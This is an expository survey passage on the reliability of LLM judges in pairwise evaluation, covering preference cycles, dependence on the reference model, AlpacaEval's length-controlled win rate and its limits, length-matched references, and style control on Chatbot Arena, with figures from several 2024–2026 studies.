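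In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's stated probabilities over four calls, two for each order of the answers, and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They then counted the prompts on which the results for three models could not fit any ranking. The count includes milder conflicts involving ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

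As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo produced conflicts on 4.0 percent of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5 percent for three of similar strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced conflicts on 21 to 23 percent in both cases. Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two judges on 200 Arena-Hard prompts.

Most of these conflicts involve weak preferences. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the three similar models, 68 prompts had a conflict, but only 23 did when the researchers removed the tie band. On 67 of the 68, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the judge's preferences. Position bias therefore seems to contribute substantially to the conflicts, and there is little evidence that this judge has stable circular preferences. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing made its preferences less dependent on order but increased the number of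 conflicts from 68 to 153.

A judge can also produce cycles if it weighs several criteria. Suppose accuracy favours A over B over C, clarity favours B over C over A, and brevity favours C over A over B. Each criterion gives a coherent ranking, but A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes this argument about language models' choices in general, so it offers one explanation for cycles that are not just noise.

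A low average rate of transitivity violations can still affect many documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found average violation rates of only 0.8 to 4.1 percent in judges' ratings of summaries, but 33 to 67 percent of the documents had at least one cycle among their summaries.

Averaging over prompts removes nearly all full cycles among models. Xu and colleagues found none in their complete table of win rates. When they used a single judge call with the answers in random order, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, but all three win rates were between 50 and 52 percent, so chance could easily explain it.

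Rankings can depend on the reference even without a full cycle. In the same table, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied in direct comparison. With Llama-3-70B as the reference, GPT-4o ranks higher, with a win rate of 68 percent to GPT-4 Turbo's 67. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher, by 72 percent to 68. The one-point lead is well within sampling error, so noise may contribute to this reversal too.

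Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference. Only four models (20 percent) held the same position in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61 percent of positions on average. This is a strict measure, since a single swap between neighbours changes two positions, but the results show that an exact rank means little unless the reference model is named.

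### Alternatives to a single reference

Comparing two candidates directly is more informative than comparing each with an outside reference, and on Arena-Hard's prompts it takes 750 comparisons instead of 1,500. For three candidates, both methods take the same number of comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. If a paper tests a new training method against an existing one, the direct comparison is the one to report, and the paper needs no outside reference.

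The table shows the number of judge calls needed for 22 models and 750 prompts, with one call per pair of models on each prompt. Judging each pair of responses in both orders doubles every figure.

| Method | Comparisons for 22 models | Comparisons to add one model | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mid-strength reference | 16,500 | 750 | Too few informative prompts |
| Three references | 49,500 | 2,250 | Part of the dependence on one reference |
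| Tournament with selected opponents | about 56,000 | 3,750 | Most of that dependence, with close opponents for each model |
| All pairs | 173,250 | 16,500 | Dependence on any single reference |

Choosing a mid-strength reference adds almost no work to the evaluation, less than any other improvement. An evaluator who doesn't know which models are in the middle can run a pilot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references. With 22 models, comparing all pairs on ten prompts takes 2,310 comparisons. A mid-strength reference doesn't remove cycles, and a model that happens to do well against it keeps its advantage.

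Using several references averages out some of these advantages. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, tau with the all-pairs ranking rose and varied less as they added randomly chosen references. A single random reference already averaged about 0.92, so adding more could raise tau by at most about 0.08. Replacing o3, which had a tau of 0.82, with a typical reference raised it more, by about 0.10.

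Comparing every pair of models removes the dependence on a single reference, although the scores still depend on which models are in the set. In Xu and colleagues' study, comparing all pairs raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, with length control in both cases. For 20 models, this means the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13. Some of the gain may come from better measurement, since their all-pairs ranking used four judge calls per comparison and AlpacaEval uses one.

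Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figures show a smaller benefit from comparing all pairs. For each of their five judges, the tau between the all-pairs ranking and human votes was within 0.015 of the average for a single reference. Comparing all pairs costs ten times as much and mainly protects against a bad reference, which a short pilot can largely do for less. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also call using reference models an efficient strategy in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*.

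Tournaments need fewer comparisons because they mostly pair models of similar strength. Xu and colleagues first compare each new model with a randomly chosen opponent. They then estimate the new model's strength, compare it with the untried opponent closest in strength, and repeat until it has had about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models. For 22 models this takes about 75 pairings instead of 231, and in their tests the results were nearly as good as with all pairs.

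This kind of matching saves fewer comparisons when there are few models to rank. *DR-Arena* (2026) used it to rank six research agents in four rounds of three pairings, for a total of 12, while comparing every pair once would have taken 15. *PsychePass* (2026) used a similar tournament to rank models as therapists and reports about twice the efficiency of a full comparison, with highly consistent rankings.

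Selective matching also affects the fitted scores if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because pairs that meet more often then have more influence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains this for arenas based on human votes. Two tournaments with the same models and judge could therefore give different scores because they arranged different matches. An analyst can correct for this by giving less weight to pairs the program was more likely to select.

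## What does length control remove, and what does it leave?

Length control removes much of the advantage a model gains by writing longer answers. It uses the judge's verdicts to estimate how strongly length affects winning, then predicts the model's win rate if its answers were the same length as the reference answers. The score still reflects the judge's other preferences, and a model can lose credit for useful content that makes its answers longer.

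The method comes from the length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval in April 2024. They treat length as a mediator, which means that the model determines how long the answer is, and the length then influences the judge. The controlled score is meant to keep only the model's direct effect on the verdict. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra length is padding or information.

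### The regression

For a candidate m, a reference b and a prompt x, the regression predicts

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x],

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The formula adds up three terms:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in a Bradley–Terry model.
- In the length term, Δ is the length of the candidate's answer minus that of the reference's, and σ is the standard deviation of this difference over all prompts. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for much more than the tenth. The coefficient φ_m gives the strength of the length effect for this candidate.
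- In the instruction term, γ_x describes how hard the prompt is for the reference model, which may be better at coding than at other tasks. The ψ coefficients let this difficulty affect each candidate to a different degree.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x for every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

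The last step sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

Length control needs no extra judge calls and changes no individual verdict. As with an ordinary win rate, the two models' scores sum to 100, and the reference model scores 50 against itself.

In an example with invented numbers, the candidate's answer to one prompt has 2,400 characters, the reference's has 1,600, and σ is 800. The model term is −0.4, φ is 1.0 and the instruction term is +0.2.

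- The length difference is 800 / 800 = 1 standard deviation, and tanh(1) = 0.76.
- With the length term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.2 = 0.56, which gives a win probability of 64 percent.
- Without it, the sum is −0.2, which gives 45 percent.

Length control lowers the candidate's predicted win rate from 64 percent to 45 percent, making it slightly more likely to lose than to win. If its answer had 4,000 characters instead of 2,400, the prediction without length control would rise only 5 points, to 69 percent, and the prediction with length control would stay at 45 percent.

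### Results on AlpacaEval

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer AlpacaEval's instructions in three ways: normally, as concisely as possible and with as much detail as possible. Raw win rates for GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent against its own normal answers. Length control narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

The table gives the lowest and highest score for each model, with the ranges also converted to Elo points.

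| Candidate | Raw win rates | Range in Elo points | Length-controlled win rates | Range in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9–64.3 | 313 | 41.9–51.6 | 68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7–24.6 | 125 | 23.0–23.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4–23.2 | 186 | 21.6–33.8 | 107 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2–24.4 | 201 | 18.2–30.3 | 116 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4–12.8 | 106 | 15.8–22.0 | 71 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0–2.9 | 66 | 4.5–6.8 | 76 |

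Length control removed more than three quarters of the range for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 it removed only about 42 percent, and both could still gain around 12 percentage points by switching from concise to detailed answers. Alpaca-7B's range grew slightly, though its raw scores are based on very few wins.

Length control is therefore incomplete, but not all of the remaining range is bias. A model told to be as brief as possible may leave out something the user needs, which a good judge should penalize, and the experiment can't separate that penalty from length bias.

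On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers tend to be shorter. GPT-4-0613, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. A fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. The 19-point gap between the two models nearly disappeared. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, since many of them used the benchmark as a target.

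With length control, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98 instead of 0.94, but the comparison covers only 38 models, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). The 0.98 was also measured with only one combination of judge and reference. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and mention the strong correlation only for AlpacaEval's default setup.

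### Truncated answers and the penalty on the length term

A developer can easily game a simple version of the regression by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the reference at about the same length. The model then loses whenever its answer is short. The regression can attribute all of those losses to length, and it then predicts a high win rate for answers of the same length as the reference.

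Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers and got a raw win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled one of 25.9 percent. They then added regularization, a weak penalty on large values of φ. When a weak model and a strong length effect explain the data about equally well, the penalty shifts the estimate towards the weak model. The length-controlled win rate for the manipulated answers fell to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

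The penalty also pulls genuine length effects towards zero. In the worked example, suppose that the candidate's answers are longer by the same amount on every prompt and that the penalty reduces φ from 1.0 to 0.8. The model term rises by 0.15 to compensate, so the controlled prediction rises from 45 to 49 percent and retains part of the length advantage. Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak and found that it had no perceptible effect on models whose outputs hadn't been manipulated to raise their scores.

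They also compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on prompts where the candidate's answer is longer and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity is the relative variation in a model's score across the three prompting styles.

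| Method | Points gained by truncation | Sensitivity to prompting style | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The regression has the lowest sensitivity and the highest correlation, while length normalization resists truncation better. None of these methods protects against manipulation unrelated to length. In 2024, a constant response irrelevant to the instructions reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent. Tsai and colleagues cite this result when they interpret their own scores.

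### Models that almost always write more

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's results on prompts where its answer is much longer than the reference's with its results on prompts where the two are similar in length. If the model's answers are almost always longer, few prompts have answers of similar length, and the equal-length prediction becomes an extrapolation.

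If a candidate's answers are on average two standard deviations longer than the reference's, and the length differences follow a bell curve, only about 18 of its 805 answers are shorter than the reference's. On two thirds of the prompts, the tanh feature lies between 0.76 and 0.995. The regression has to extrapolate from this narrow band to zero, where the lengths are equal, so its prediction depends heavily on whether tanh is the right curve.

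In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions at five prescribed lengths and compared these answers with its normal ones, which average 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
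| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Length control works fairly well for answers of up to about 700 words, cutting the range of scores from 50 points to about 10. At 913 words, the controlled score drops by 18 points, although the raw score drops by only 4. Answers that long are probably somewhat worse, and Hu and colleagues suggest that they become less consistent. But an unreliable extrapolation would explain the much bigger drop in the controlled score, since nearly all of these answers must be longer than the reference's.

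### When length carries information

A judge may prefer a longer answer because it contains more information. Hu and colleagues split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with a form of entropy, and it usually grows with length.

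To test this split, they varied one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times tripled its length but left its information mass unchanged. Its win rate against the single copy fell below 50 percent. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the normal information mass also lost, while more detailed answers without such flaws won more often. The judge's preferences evidently depended on more than length. However, the split is still an assumption, and so is treating the two parts as additive.

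Later experiments suggest that judges differ in how much they favour length. Soumik (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. A score of +1 means that the judge always preferred the longer answer, and −1 that it always preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12. On 25 other pairs, where the short answer was a cut-off version of the long one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time.

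A judge such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can reward both padding and completeness. The regression uses only the number of characters, so it estimates a single coefficient for both. Setting that coefficient's term to zero removes the deserved credit for completeness along with the undeserved credit for padding.

People also prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of speech models, human raters showed a length preference of 12.9 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for language-model judges. If the aim is to predict human votes, removing the whole length effect overcorrects, because human raters share most of it.

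Length control doesn't solve the problem of answers that are detailed but wrong, because a confident wrong answer can be as long as a correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. When the more informative answer was misleading in 32 percent of cases, the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When it was misleading in 50 percent of cases, they did only slightly better than guessing.

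### AdapAlpaca's length-matched references

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, controls length before the judge sees the answers, so it needs no regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each length band in the table above. The judge compares a candidate's answer with the reference from the same band. For example, it compares a 500-word answer with a reference of 400 to 600 words.

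They also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the answers, five for each part of the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo, the candidate, answered under three prompts. One asked for brevity, one for detail, and one, called "quality enhancement", for a detailed, relevant and logical response. All figures in the table are win rates.

| Prompt | People, standard reference | People, matched reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Judge, matched reference |
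|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 |

With matched references, the judge's win rates were within about 1 point of the human ones on average. With the standard reference, the length-controlled scores were 16.4 points away from human preferences. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

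That comparison is a poor test of the regression, which is meant to predict preferences between answers of equal length, because people were comparing short answers with long ones. The human results with matched references are a better target. Against them, length control cuts the average error by about half, from 11.6 points to 5.7.

Length control increases the average error for the other two models in the study, from 5.8 to 10.3 points for Llama 3 70B and from 4.4 to 8.8 for Qwen1.5-72B. Most of the problem comes from concise answers, because the regression raises the scores of poor short answers too much. Llama's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.7 percent, but people preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's short answers only 7.2 percent of the time.

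Length control also put two of GPT-4 Turbo's prompts in the wrong order. People ranked the quality enhancement answers above the merely detailed ones with either reference, but the length-controlled scores put quality enhancement almost 5 points lower. In this case, the correction seems to have removed credit for quality.

Matched references also help show how much of a training gain is due to length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO made the 7B model's answers about 80 words longer and raised its win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval but 3.2 on AdapAlpaca. For the 70B model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when answers were compared with references of similar length.

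AdapAlpaca has its own weaknesses. Each length band is 200 words wide, so a 20-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one. References written to a prescribed length may be unnatural, especially the longest. Candidates that write at different lengths are also compared with different references, and the short references are much easier to beat. GPT-4 Turbo's answers of under 200 words win only 20.7 percent of comparisons with its normal answers. A candidate's score therefore measures how well it writes at its chosen length, but not whether that length was a good choice.

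### Few losses near the ceiling

Length control should also become less precise as win rates approach 100 percent. This follows from the regression formula but is not a published finding.

A candidate that wins 97 percent of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts loses only about 24. The regression estimates the length effect from whether those losses are more common when the candidate's answer is relatively short. Suppose 8 of them fall in the half of the prompts where its length advantage is greatest and 16 in the other half. The win rates are then 98 and 96 percent, and the odds of winning differ by a factor of two, or about 120 Elo points. A split at least this uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time even if length had no effect.

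The standard error of a plain win rate over 805 prompts is about 12 Elo points at 50 percent and 36 at 97 percent. Predicting the result at equal length multiplies this by roughly

√(1 + (a / s)²),

where a is the average of the tanh feature and s is its standard deviation. If the candidate's answers are as often shorter as longer, a is close to zero and length control costs almost no precision. For the candidate whose answers are longer by two standard deviations on average, a is 0.86 and s is 0.25, so the factor is about 3.6. Its standard error grows to 44 Elo points at a win rate of 50 percent and 128 at 97 percent.

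The calculation treats each verdict as a plain win or loss and leaves out the instruction term and the penalty. AlpacaEval's recorded probabilities contain somewhat more information than 24 losses. The penalty makes the estimate more stable but weakens the correction. When the data contain little information about φ, even a weak penalty pulls it towards zero, which moves the controlled score back towards the raw one. A stronger reference model solves this problem because it produces more losses.

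### Tests and successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges might make length control unnecessary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found correlations below 0.011 between length differences and verdicts for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench. They suggest that evaluators using standard pairwise instructions no longer need to treat length bias as a main concern, but warn that they tested only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

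The 21 judges include all five from Soumik's experiment. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation with length was 0.0011 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.0025, yet in that experiment both clearly preferred the longer answer when the extra text added nothing. In ordinary pairs, length varies with many other features, so a correlation near zero can hide a real preference for padding, and experiments that change only the length are a better test.

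Researchers still report length-controlled scores, often next to the raw ones, and some interpret the difference. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new training method with ordinary DPO in 16 settings. The new method had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 settings but the higher raw win rate in only 9. In 14 settings, its controlled score also exceeded its raw score by a larger margin than DPO's did. *AdaDPO* interprets this as a sign that the new method exploits length less. This is plausible because the method's answers were shorter in 12 settings, but any model that writes less than GPT-4 Turbo tends to gain from the correction, so a large margin mostly shows that the answers are short.

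Length control can also be a convenient explanation for a disappointing result. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's low AlpacaEval score to length control because its answers were around 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. When a paper also reports raw win rates, readers can check such an explanation, because a gap caused by length control should shrink or disappear in the raw scores.

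Arena-Hard 2.0 has a built-in length control option that adds answer length as a feature to the Bradley–Terry fit. This changes only the final calculation, not the answers or verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this option to compare training methods that produce answers of very different lengths. The fit can also include formatting features such as headings and lists.

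Different corrections for length can give different results. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) applied two of them to AlpacaEval verdicts from three judges. One kept only the prompts on which the candidate's answer was within 25 percent of the reference's length. The other fitted a logistic regression for each model and evaluated it at a length difference of zero.

Some preferences remained after both corrections. All three judges still preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, so its longer answers don't explain its lead.

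The comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B was less stable. Claude's answers averaged 1,471 characters and Qwen's 2,577. Every judge ranked Qwen higher on raw win rates, but two of the three preferred Claude on prompts where the answers had similar lengths. Which model ranked higher after length control depended on both the judge and the correction method. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length drops many prompts, and not necessarily the same ones for each model, while the other correction relies on the shape of a fitted curve. When two models differ this much in answer length and the corrections disagree, the data don't support ranking them by quality alone.

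## Which style and formatting features still move the verdict?

Apart from length, formatting has the clearest effect on judges. In one experiment, four of five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Confident wording, citations and an emotional tone also change some verdicts. The usual remedy is style control, a regression that estimates the effect of such features and removes it from each model's score. It can only correct for features the analyst has measured, and it may also remove some real differences in quality.

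### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for Chatbot Arena. The team wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. They added one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = logistic(s_i − s_j + w·x).

Here x holds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and w holds one coefficient for each. The last three features come from Markdown, a simple markup in which hash signs make headings and asterisks make bold text. Each difference is relative to the total:

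x = (feature_i − feature_j) / (feature_i + feature_j).

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalizes the features so that their coefficients are comparable. Style control fits one set of coefficients for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's length control.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, formatting only | Coefficient, length only |
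|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the regression measures features in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points, enough to win 56 percent of votes against an equally strong model. Increasing all three formatting features by one standard deviation adds only 13 points in total. The same increase appears to add 37 points when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to formatting.

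The correction changed the ranking considerably, partly because many models shared a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
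| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models that had tied for sixth place ended up between fourth and eighteenth. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Arena-Hard later adopted the same kind of correction, using a judge's verdicts instead of human votes. It lowered the score of o1-mini, the benchmark's top model in November 2024, by about 191 Elo points. The correction's coefficients describe the judge's preferences, which can differ a great deal from the public's.

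### Tone, and Arena's practice in 2026

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each chatbot reply on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference (−0.004). With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

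LMArena planned to offer this control in every leaderboard category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry for it. Style control itself is still in use, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Since August 2025, the search leaderboard has used ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default, because Arena noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently.

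In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Both concern votes from ordinary chats that the site turned into comparisons partway through. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

### The same content in Markdown and in prose

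Experiments that change only the style give more direct evidence than a regression does. Soumik, whose length tests showed that judges differ in how they rate padded answers, also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders.

The style score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. A score b corresponds to a Markdown win rate of 50 × (1 + b) percent.

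| Judge | Style score | Win rate of Markdown | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, layout alone could therefore let a model win 88 percent of comparisons against a model with the same content. Each topic score is based on only 20 comparisons, but the difference between mathematics and creative writing is large for every judge except Llama.

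The preference for formatting is separate from the preference for length. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers in the length test but strongly preferred Markdown. Correcting its verdicts for length alone would leave most of the Markdown preference in place.

Soumik and a volunteer also compared the two versions in 30 pairs, and picked Markdown 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked Markdown 97 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90 percent, Claude 83 percent, Llama 73 percent and GPT-4o 53 percent. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it picked prose only 3 percent of the time and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win for Markdown raises its rate to 85 percent.

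There were only two readers, and they agreed on just 53 percent of the pairs. The margin of error on their combined rate is about 13 percentage points. Even if the true rate were 70 percent, the gap between people and three of the judges would still be wide.

Asking the judge to analyze the answers step by step before choosing helped somewhat, lowering the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Swapping the order of the answers changed the average score by at most 0.06.

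A third method combined step-by-step analysis, a scoring rubric and swapped order. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, but the style score also rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can evidently agree with people more often overall and still reward layout as much as before. Soumik recommends giving both answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but neither was among the study's nine methods.

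### Better formatting on the worse answer

Soumik's pairs show how a judge behaves when the content doesn't favor either response. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether style can outweigh a real difference in quality. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 types of bias, including length, formatting, citations, assertiveness and emotional tone.

For each type, the researchers started with 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the stylistic features, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept those on which it still agreed with the human preference.

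The benchmark tested 18 judges. Seven were reward models, which score each answer instead of writing a verdict. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. The table shows this percentage for six of the other judges.

| Judge | Formatting | Length | Citations | Assertiveness | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
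| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 30.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | 41.2 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 22.3 |

Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet about twice as often as length did, while the reverse was true for o4-mini, so no single correction would suit both. The reward models were often worse, with formatting misleading them in 20 to 50 percent of cases.

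These rates are much lower than the near-unanimous preferences in Soumik's experiment. The judges are mostly different models, but the difference in design probably explains much of the gap, because formatting sways a verdict more easily when the answers are otherwise equal. Leaderboard comparisons between closely matched models are more like Soumik's experiment.

The filter may also have made the formatting test too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored Markdown the most among Soumik's judges, so Zhou and colleagues probably discarded some of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive. The filter kept only 304 of the 500 formatting pairs, compared with 397 of the 500 pairs for emotional tone.

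The measure can also overstate a judge's sensitivity, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Across all 12 types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 such changes in 4,504 cases, but it also made 291 changes from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of 21.5 points. For strong judges, much of the reported sensitivity may be noise or a side effect of the rewriting.

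Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the overall share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 26.9 to 10.8 percent. The same training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7 percent. But the judge trained with them scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general tests of judging.

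### Why confounding survives the adjustment

Style control relies on three assumptions that each fail to some degree: the regression includes every relevant feature, each feature has the same effect everywhere, and a model's style varies enough to separate the effect of style from the model's strength.

If confident wording adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, and one model always has this advantage over its opponents, a regression without a term for confidence adds the 0.2 to the model's strength and inflates its rating by 35 Elo points. LMSYS's coefficients for formatting show how much a missing feature can matter, since they shrink by about two thirds when the regression also includes length.

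Human votes also depend on features that don't appear in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard based on votes by Scale's chat users, controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. A language-model judge receives finished text, so loading time affects only the human rankings used to check the judge.

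Adding more features doesn't guarantee a clean estimate, because the new ones may also reflect quality. One of LMArena's examples of a "negative" tone is a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The answer given is that she has seven sisters, but the correct answer is one. A voter who rejected that reply may have objected more to the mistake than to the tone.

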